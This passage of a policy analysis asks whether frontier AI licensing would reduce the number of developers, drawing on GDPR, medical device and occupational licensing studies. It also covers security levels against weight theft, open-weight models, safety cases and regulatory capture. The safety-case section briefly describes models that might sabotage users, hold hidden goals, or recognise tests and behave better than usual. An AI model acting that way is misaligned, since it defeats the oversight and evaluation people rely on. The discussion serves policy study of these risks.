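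*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them within a year. Exits rose from about 100,000 apps a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

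The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group. The law applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, so Janßen and her co-authors could not find a part of the world where it did not apply. Within a year, 42.1% of the apps from European developers had gone. For six countries outside Europe, including Japan and India, the share was between 37.7% and 50%. This could mean that the law affected developers everywhere, or that Google caused the exits.

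Kollnig and Binns, of the University of Oxford (2022), think Google caused most of the app exits from its Play Store after the GDPR took effect. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements. It then removed those that did not, which was the first big cleanup in the store's ten-year history. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after GDPR enforcement began, not much more than before. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for so many developers to leave the worldwide market over a European law.

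Google's cleanup explains the exits better than it explains the fall in entry. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google does not control. However, the decline began in the second half of 2017, well before enforcement. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have passed its peak. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the research by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, also finds serious reason to doubt the app study.

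Even if the law caused the entire effect, little of it would carry over to frontier AI. In the entry model, fixed costs must rise roughly fourfold to halve the number of companies. Legal advice alone might quadruple the fixed costs of an app that one person wrote in a few weeks, but a license would have to cost about $12 billion to do the same for a developer with fixed costs of $4 billion.

One finding may apply better to AI. The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, so users hardly missed them. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as entry overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so whatever discouraged unpromising apps also prevented some successful ones. Investors in AI companies also have difficulty predicting which ones will succeed.

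#### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. They subtracted the American change from the European one to remove the effect of anything that influenced both places equally. In data from July 2017 to September 2018, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week after enforcement began, and raised 39.6% less money per deal on average, than if it had followed the American trend.

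The study's data were later extended to cover January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) gives the published result as a 26.1% reduction in monthly deals relative to the United States. The reduction was 30.3% for companies no more than three years old. The effects were largest in the first six months.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that European deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues also compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that do not. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries relative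 to the others. This is better evidence than the original comparison, because a general slump in Europe would have hurt both groups of industries.

Martin and von Grafenstein still treat these results as unconfirmed and point out that venture investment in Europe kept growing until 2021. The law may therefore have slowed growth without causing investment to fall. Fewer deals also don't necessarily mean fewer companies, since a company can raise money later or from another source.

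A new frontier developer would face a similar problem, because it depends on investors who would have to guess whether an agency will approve its model. But the median European deal in the 2018 study was only $1.42 million, about what MiniMax was spending on research computing and staff every two days in 2025. Someone investing a billion dollars can easily afford lawyers to study the rules, but also has far more to lose if the agency refuses permission. The effect on frontier AI could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on European startups.

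#### Web technology vendors

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising tools, visitor statistics and other services. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, use of these vendors had fallen by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Silicon Continent, a commentary site, names Facebook and Google as the main winners.

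Much of this was temporary. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, websites had largely returned to their earlier level of vendor use by the end of 2018, though their use of advertising technology was still about 6% lower. Silicon Continent reports that the largest vendors' gains also shrank, except in the category that mattered most to regulators.

Concentration measures how customers divide their business among vendors, so it can rise even if no vendor closes and no newcomer is deterred. Under the GDPR, websites may have kept large vendors because they could not judge whether small ones complied with the law. A frontier license would serve as official proof of compliance, which the GDPR did not give small vendors.

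The GDPR also shows how much difficulty a vague standard can cause. Six years after enforcement began, nearly 80% of German companies in a survey that reviewers Martin and von Grafenstein cite had not fully implemented the law, and about as many named legal uncertainty as a key challenge. Martin would reduce the requirements, while von Grafenstein would mainly clarify how to meet them.

### Medical device approval

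The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a high-risk medical device before a company can sell it. The company submits evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA can refuse. The FDA can approve any number of devices and companies. Of the entry rules in the three fields, the one for medical devices is most like the frontier licenses in the bills before Congress.

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of device with the companies that followed it. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

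Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, even though new technology might be expected to take longer to evaluate. They fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers waited longer largely because neither they nor the officials knew what evidence would be enough. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with their being less able to afford the wait. They could still enter the market later, so this finding is more about the order in which companies enter than how many do.

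In frontier AI, the leading companies would usually be the pioneers. If an agency had already worked out how to test a new capability on OpenAI's model, a company that submitted a similar model a few months later might get approval faster. Its lag behind OpenAI would shrink, and the number of developers within seven months of the lead could even increase.

The length of the waits is a bigger problem. A device can sell for many years, so its maker can recover from a delay of 7.2 months, but the same delay could eliminate about 60% of the revenue from an AI model with a sales life of one year. A full 21-month review would take longer than the model's entire sales life. The device studies therefore provide little evidence about reviews of 60 or 90 days, but they show that reviews can take much longer.

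Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of medical device for which the FDA had loosened its rules with types whose rules had not changed. After the change, more companies entered the market and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. New technology increased most among small companies and those with little experience of regulation. A brief on this research from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that patients and companies are missing up to $55 billion a year in benefits, if the results hold for all 2,500 device types in the FDA's Class II. It also reports that looser rules can make products safer.

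This is the clearest evidence in any of the three fields that an approval requirement without a cap can keep companies out. Presumably, at least some of the companies that entered after the FDA relaxed its rules could have entered before but had decided that approval was not worth the expense. However, the FDA had years of experience with the device types it chose and probably relaxed the rules where it saw the least danger, so the finding on safety may not apply to AI models with abilities nobody has tested before. A company entering an established device market can also learn from designs already on sale, and it does not need billions of dollars of computing before it has a product.

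### Occupational licensing

About a fifth of American workers, from doctors to florists, are in occupations that require a government license, according to *A Response to "New Closed Shop"* (Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons, 2018). Applicants typically have to complete training, pass an exam and pay a fee, and everyone who does so can get a license. Many occupations require a license in some states but not in others, so economists can compare states with and without the requirement.

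In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used differences in licensing between states to measure its effects. They found that licensing raises wages and the hours each person works, but reduces the number of people in the occupation. Consumers pay higher prices, and the extra value they place on licensed workers makes up for only 80% of the increase. Workers' higher wages make up for only 60% of what it cost them to get the license, so even those who get one are worse off, on average, than they would be without the requirement. Altogether, licensing reduces the value an occupation creates for workers and consumers by about 12%, and workers bear 70% of the loss.

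Other estimates of the effect on entry are large too. A Cato Institute research brief estimates that licensing reduces labor supply by 17% to 27%, based partly on comparisons of workers on either side of a state border. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* uses newer data, from 2017 to 2022, and compares occupations within the same state and year. When the number of restrictions on an occupation rose by 10%, hourly wages rose by 3.3% and employment fell by 4.4%, mainly in low-wage jobs.

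Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, disagrees with nearly all of this. She also compared states, but found that licensing neither raised wages nor reduced entry. If anything, more people entered, especially women and minorities. In her view, a license replaces informal hiring through personal contacts with published steps that an outsider can follow. Deyo and colleagues replied that studies have historically found fewer people employed and higher wages. Most of the evidence supports them, including the 2017–2022 data. Redbird's explanation is still plausible for some occupations, and it fits Stern's finding that approvals went faster once the FDA had published guidelines.

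If licensing reduced the number of frontier developers by the percentage estimated in the Cato brief, it would remove one or two of the eight that existed in September 2026, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentage. Training for a license can take a worker months, which is a large part of the investment needed to start a modest job, while the $100 million license in the earlier example would be a far smaller share of Anthropic's costs. A worker can also switch to an occupation that needs no license. A company built to train frontier models has few comparable alternatives, so it should be more willing to pay.

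According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kleiner and Soltas caution that their method reveals little about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. A federal AI license would also apply in every state, leaving no unlicensed state for comparison. Research cited in a Cato Institute brief found that state-specific licenses reduced workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licenses had no such effect. An AI developer sells in every state at once, so fifty separate licenses would burden it even more than they burden a worker who moves once.

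### Whether the studies separate fewer entrants from costlier entry

Most of these studies measure either the cost of entry or the number of entrants, and some measure neither directly.

| Study | Cost of entry | Number of entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues, apps | Inferred from higher usage per new app | Fell by about half, but the cause is in dispute |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman, venture investment | Not measured | Counts deals, not companies |
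| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, web vendors | Not measured | Measures market shares |
| Stern, devices | At least 7% of the total for a pioneer's extra wait | Shows which companies go first |
| Rogers, devices | Not separated from other effects of looser rules | Rose when the FDA loosened its rules |
| Kleiner and Soltas, occupations | Higher wages repay only 60% | Fell |

Kleiner and Soltas come closest to separating two effects of licensing, and they found both. Fewer people enter, and those who do lose more by meeting the requirements than they gain from the license. Together with Rogers's results, this is good evidence that licensing can reduce the number of entrants even when there is no cap and every qualified applicant can get a license.

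None of the studies shows how much a license must cost before an industry with eight very large companies loses one. In an occupation with thousands of workers, some are always close to leaving, so even a small increase in cost drives a few out. With only eight companies, as in the entry model, there may be none that close to leaving.

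## License conditions some developers cannot meet

A license can carry a condition that money alone does not satisfy. The entry model leaves out such conditions because it treats a license as a cost, which a rich enough developer can always pay. Meeting a condition may take years, help that only a government can give, or evidence of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce. A condition may also conflict with a company's whole way of doing business. Such conditions can reduce the number of frontier developers even in a large market with no cap.

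### Security against state-backed thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without restrictions and without repeating the training, so several of the licensing plans include security requirements. The usual measure of security is the five security levels (SL) that RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, defined after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier companies.

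| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Industry best practice throughout the company |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage of weights, guarded data centers, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
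| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while its answers are mostly short texts. If data could leave the machines at only one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes, which would give guards time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful.

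No company can achieve SL5 at present. RAND judged it "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what developers would have to do to be ready by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer would train its model on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that follow the government's rules for secret intelligence material. Each copy of the weights would stay in one building, and any large transfer would travel on encrypted disks. These limits might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers.

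Money can speed up only part of this work. Chip makers need years to add security features, and Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still lacked some of the necessary ones. Private companies also cannot vet their staff as a government does before it grants a security clearance. A developer might therefore need a classified contract or a new law to reach SL5. A newcomer would have less influence over chip makers and officials than OpenAI or Google would, but it could design its buildings for the standard from the start.

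Today's frontier companies are roughly at SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which means they are not secure against states. Their own claims are similar. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said their security would stop extremists from stealing weights, though *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* questioned these claims. Anthropic's standard at the time was protection against non-state attackers, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). Google DeepMind's plans go up to about SL4, but AI Lab Watch notes that this is only a recommendation, for when AI does almost all of the company's AI research.

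Even SL3 may overstate some developers' security. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. They used the model, but there are no reports that they copied its weights. The incident still matters here because SL3 requires a company to secure its suppliers as well as itself.

If an agency accepted the companies' own security claims, four of the eight frontier developers of September 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) would qualify for a license requiring SL3. Others might qualify if they had to, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in eleven published safety policies. None of the eight is known to claim SL4 for its whole operation, so requiring it immediately could leave no licensed developers.

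Strict security requirements might also hinder future companies. RAND has extended its security levels to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which are harder to contain than weights because they are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The SL5 draft restricts what the most trusted employees may do after they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and a license with broad restrictions of this kind could make it harder for others to do the same.

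### Control after release

Securing model weights is pointless for a developer that publishes them. Open-weight developers have a further problem with licensing because they lose control of a model once they release its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that sells access runs the model on its own computers or a cloud provider's, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off. After a developer publishes the weights, other people run their own copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

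A developer cannot monitor or recall copies of a model's weights that people have downloaded, or withdraw access to them. A license that requires any of these therefore rules out publishing weights, whatever the developer's budget. Marcus called for a power of recall in 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop distributing a model, but copies already downloaded would still work.

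Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung et al. in July 2023 with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A developer could therefore satisfy a safety condition on the model itself only by keeping the weights private and offering the public a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Howard argued that the few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else and could use it to build the next model faster. Others would try to steal the weights, train their own models or take over the licensing board. He called licensing "a potent centralization force" and wanted the government to regulate risky uses instead.

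The first step is too strong, because a licensing agency does not have to demand a guarantee. Regulators license aircraft even though some crash. But they can ground an aircraft type after a crash, while nobody can recall published weights. An agency would therefore have good reason to be stricter with an open-weight model than with the same model offered only as a service.

Howard's argument is also more about who can use frontier models than about how many companies build them. He estimated that training one cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded, and he expected many to do it privately. Staying at the frontier has since become far more expensive, which makes the private models he expected less likely but strengthens his case that most people will have full access to a frontier model only if somebody publishes one.

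Meta had the most to lose from licensing in 2023. It published its first LLaMA model that February and Llama 2 in July, the month of Howard's essay, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Open-source programmers also saw licensing as a threat to their work. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries described the licensing of model makers as part of a campaign to destroy open-source AI.

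Supporters of licensing replied that only models above the threshold would need a license, as Altman had told Ossoff. This was a good answer in mid-2023, because only OpenAI had a model of GPT-4's scale and it kept the weights private. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reported a similar answer about a new federal bill that reserved full licensing for companies with very large revenue and spending. According to an early reading, the bill would not kill open source, although the regulator could move the thresholds.

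The answer no longer works for the best open-weight models. Raschka measured how far each major open-weight model trailed the closed models on the day its weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. All five lags were within the seven-month cutoff for a frontier developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still about three months behind on December 3, so any threshold low enough to cover the frontier developers would also cover its developer, Moonshot.

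Lambert counts Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies that publish weights, and they were four of the eight frontier developers in September. A ban on publishing weights would not necessarily remove any of them, because a company can publish some models and keep others private, or stop publishing and sell access. Meta and Alibaba have other businesses to support such a change. A less established company would find the change harder if customers chose its model mainly because they could run and alter it themselves.

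An agency could also write a less strict condition that let a developer sell access first and publish the weights some months later, if nothing serious had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the related point that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which leaves time to give warning and prepare. A developer that followed this rule would still count as a frontier developer because of the version it sold.

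Alternatively, the license could allow publication of any model without dangerous capabilities. Anthropic took roughly this position in July 2026, when it did not sign a letter in favor of open weights that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and over a hundred others signed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A license like this might therefore allow most open-weight models at first but exclude the best of them soon afterward. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

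### Proof of safety

Marcus also wanted developers to make a safety case before a wide release. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case for a frontier model has to show that the system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The developer divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about the risk that the company's models might sabotage the people using them. One claim is about what to expect before testing, given the company's experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a research model that is subtly misaligned. Another is based on tests before release, which found no consistent, dangerous goals of the model's own and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

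Arguments like these can make a disaster seem unlikely, but it is hard to quantify the risk. Suppose an agency wanted 95% confidence that a model would do serious harm in fewer than one use in a million. Even if the model never failed, the developer would need about three million independent tests. These would be of little use if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to watch for this behavior, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary.

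Those guidelines, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives a score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any such run at the frontier. A colleague who did not help write the safety argument writes a report looking for holes in it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. But OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making one as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent.

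If the law demanded the rigor of a nuclear safety case now, probably no developer could get a license for a new frontier model. The requirement would then act as a moratorium until research improved, even though anyone could apply. It would be hardest on newcomers, which have no earlier models to sell in the meantime. An agency that accepted any well-organized document would exclude nobody. The strictest standard an agency could set without stopping every developer is the best safety argument that developers can now make, and that standard would favor companies with large safety teams and long records of testing.

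Outside assessments are easier to obtain but narrower in scope. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A license that required a passing grade would have excluded two of September's eight frontier developers. Either could presumably pass later by changing its practices, since companies do move in the ranking. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index compares how carefully companies behave, but a company can be more careful than its rivals and still release a dangerous model.

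Assessors can learn more by working inside a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess the alignment and safeguards of the company's models and the systems that monitor them. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information from the results. A licensing agency could use such reports as evidence, but it would have to investigate whatever the scope or redactions left out and decide how much risk is acceptable.

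### The First Amendment

In the United States, requiring a license to publish weights might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government requires permission before someone can publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that nobody knows yet whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

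The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing his encryption source code abroad. The court later withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The case for protecting weights is also weaker than the case for protecting source code, because programmers read code to learn one another's ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. However, researchers do study published weights, and a developer that publishes them is sharing the result of its research.

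These protections are well established. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to forbid a film, and to prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment. Similar rules for AI would help a small developer, which could otherwise wait indefinitely for an answer. But they would be hard to combine with a safety case, which requires the developer to prove that its model is safe, because *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government.

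If courts treated model weights as speech, open-weight developers would have the strongest protection against a license requirement. They are also the developers that the other license conditions are most likely to exclude. Selling access to a private model looks more like an ordinary service, so requiring a license for it would probably be easier to defend.

### Developers outside the United States

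An American license would bind companies in the United States and, if Congress wrote it that way, foreign companies that sell there. It would not stop Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek from training models in China. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed Chinese models, which would affect most business customers. Stopping individuals from downloading the weights would be much harder. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have required a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model, but an agency would have to find the copies to enforce this.

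A strict condition on open weights could therefore remove American open-weight models while leaving Chinese ones available. That would be an odd result for a safety law, because by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American one.

A national license could even increase the number of frontier developers, because whether a developer counts as one depends on how far it is behind the leader. Suppose the United States required a safety case that no developer could make, and the best American model stayed at its September score of 162.5 on Epoch AI's scale. If the Chinese company Z.ai, then at 152.0, kept improving at the recent rate of 14 points a year, it would take about two months to come within seven months of the lead. It might improve more slowly, because developers behind the lead learn partly from the leaders' new models.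 But the three Chinese companies already within seven months would stay there, and one of them would take the lead if the halt lasted long enough.

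## Agency discretion and regulatory capture

Officials decide whether a developer has met the conditions for a license. If the conditions are vague, officials can exclude companies that the law appears to admit. Critics expect officials to favor companies they already know. They call this regulatory capture, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes as industry steering regulation to its own advantage.

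### How much officials would have to judge

Safety standards work best when officials can test a product in the way people will use it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crash tests, which imitate common road accidents. A frontier model has no single intended use, so nobody can list in advance the situations it should handle safely. If the law required only that a model be safe, officials would have to choose which uses to test and how often the model would be allowed to fail.

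Some licensing choices are political. In the week of Altman's 2023 testimony, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* predicted that Republicans and Democrats would disagree sharply about what counts as disinformation. Any chatbot can produce disinformation, so an official who could refuse a license on that ground could refuse almost any developer.

Officials would also have to decide when an updated model needs a new license. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA has begun to approve plans for limited future changes to medical AI, so that makers do not have to reapply for each one. A company catching up with the leaders tends to make larger changes and would probably have to reapply more often.

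Even officials whom nobody has lobbied may take longer to review an unfamiliar company. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, modeled this mathematically in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In his model, the regulator learns about a company from each product it submits, so a company that applies often can expect faster approval even if its products are no better. OpenAI would submit several AI models a year, while a newcomer might submit one. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell warned that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if the government copied it too simply.

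One remedy for delay is a deadline after which approval is automatic. A drug company, for example, can start testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects. Such a rule would most help applicants the agency doesn't know, because they would otherwise wait longest. But officials could evade it by asking for more information and restarting the deadline, or by rejecting every application they had not finished. If they did neither, a short-staffed agency would end up approving dangerous models it had not finished reviewing.

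Congress could limit automatic approval to models no more capable than one the agency has already licensed. This would help a company a few months behind the leader, but it would still carry some risk because two equally capable models can have very different safeguards.

### Dependence on the companies for expertise

Blumenthal warned that companies would outmatch a poorly funded agency. The Romney group's 2024 bill authorized $50 million for its new office, less than Anthropic spent on research and development every day in the first half of 2026. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire, train and keep enough technical staff. An agency short of such staff would have to ask developers to explain their own models, and might adopt the developers' tests as well.

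Mark and Scher recommend modeling some official tests on industry standards, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, because this would help the government persuade a court that it was restricting no more than necessary. But a test can favor the company that wrote it. Suppose a framework relies on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, and the agency makes this compulsory. A newcomer whose model does not write out its reasoning would fail, even if the newcomer had another reliable way to detect the same danger.

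Licensing could make officials more dependent on the companies they license over time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would give AI companies more power in policy debates. The companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand what the models can do. If only licensed companies had worked on the best models, officials would have few other people to ask.

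Occupational licensing shows how far insiders can control entry to a field, though such extreme control is unlikely in AI. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. They also cite a historical account of medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, in which licensing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, dramatically reduced the share of African Americans. Even if a license was open to anyone with the right training, people already in the occupation could decide who got that training.

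Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture. Such rules can stop an official from owning shares in a developer or leaving to work for one, but they don't give the official independent knowledge of how a new model works.

Outside auditors could supply more of that knowledge. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of the work by Guha and colleagues, recommends audits under government oversight, because officials could then check companies' claims without a much larger staff. An auditor that works for several developers can also compare them. But if the developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. The agency could assign the auditors itself and collect the fees from the developers.

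Guha and colleagues also suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under an agency's supervision before licensing begins. Officials would gain experience, and they would already be familiar with any newcomer that had taken part when it applied for a license.

### The argument that licensing protects incumbents

At the May 2023 hearing, Marcus described capture as regulation that does little for safety, with the result that "we just keep out the little players". According to Hendrix's transcript, he compared it to greenwashing. Hawley said a hundred years of history supported the fear of capture. Blumenthal said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures.

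None of the three concluded that the government should leave AI alone. Marcus doubted that Hawley's alternative, letting people harmed by AI sue, would work quickly enough, because a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

Kapoor and Narayanan opposed licensing altogether. They called the lobbying for it regulatory capture and predicted that under licensing only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models. They also thought a license would be unenforceable, because training gets cheaper so quickly. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open-weight models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. They argued that licensing would delay unlicensed developers from reaching any given level of capability by a few years at most.

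The objections that a license cannot be enforced and that it would keep competitors out seem to conflict, but both can be partly right. A license could keep out companies that sell openly to businesses, because they have to obey the law, even though criminal groups and foreign laboratories may evade it. The enforcement objection is weakest at the frontier, where a developer needs billions of dollars and very visible data centers. The government could probably enforce a license there, which makes the objection about competition more serious.

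That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it published open-weight models and a strict license might have stopped it. It was also as much an incumbent as the companies they led, so not all large companies expected to gain from licensing.

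Guha and colleagues, who have no company to defend, also consider licensing "particularly susceptible to capture". They point to the drug industry, where competition is limited and the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.141 billion in one study. That figure shows how expensive an approval system can become even without a cap on the number of companies, but it doesn't measure capture, because much of the money pays for trials that show whether a drug works.

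The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt small companies. A July 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham went furthest in this direction. It would have required licenses only of dominant platforms, defined by number of users and sales. A new company could have reached the frontier and become large before it needed a license. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so this kind of licensing could miss a dangerous model from a small company.

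### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in October 2025 describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

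Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman had defended the company and that Amodei had rejected the charge. Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption covers only the law's main duties, but the law requires no license, so the law could hardly have kept many startups out.

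The charge became more relevant in 2026, when Anthropic asked for stronger government powers. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Their column was about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asking for strict limits on the same day.

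If market leaders want regulation to protect their lead, these three companies would probably ask for it, since they have led the field since GPT-4. But they also see the most capable models first, so they would be the first to worry if the models were dangerous.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that Sacks would rather make developers pay for the harm their products cause than make them seek approval. This is close to Hawley's 2023 proposal. Sacks called the fear of AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The main advantage of liability over licensing is that officials cannot use it to keep developers out of the market. However, liability is easier on newcomers partly because it protects the public from them less. A startup with few assets could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat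 of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would deter Google.

Noah (2026) shares Sacks's suspicion but not his conclusion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* argues that Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but it also opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

So far the companies have had little success. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that their warnings had met political intransigence in Washington. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability. The companies evidently do not control Congress or the White House, but a licensing agency would be easier to influence because its staff would deal with the same few companies every week and the public would rarely pay attention.

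### Comparing the charge with the companies' lobbying

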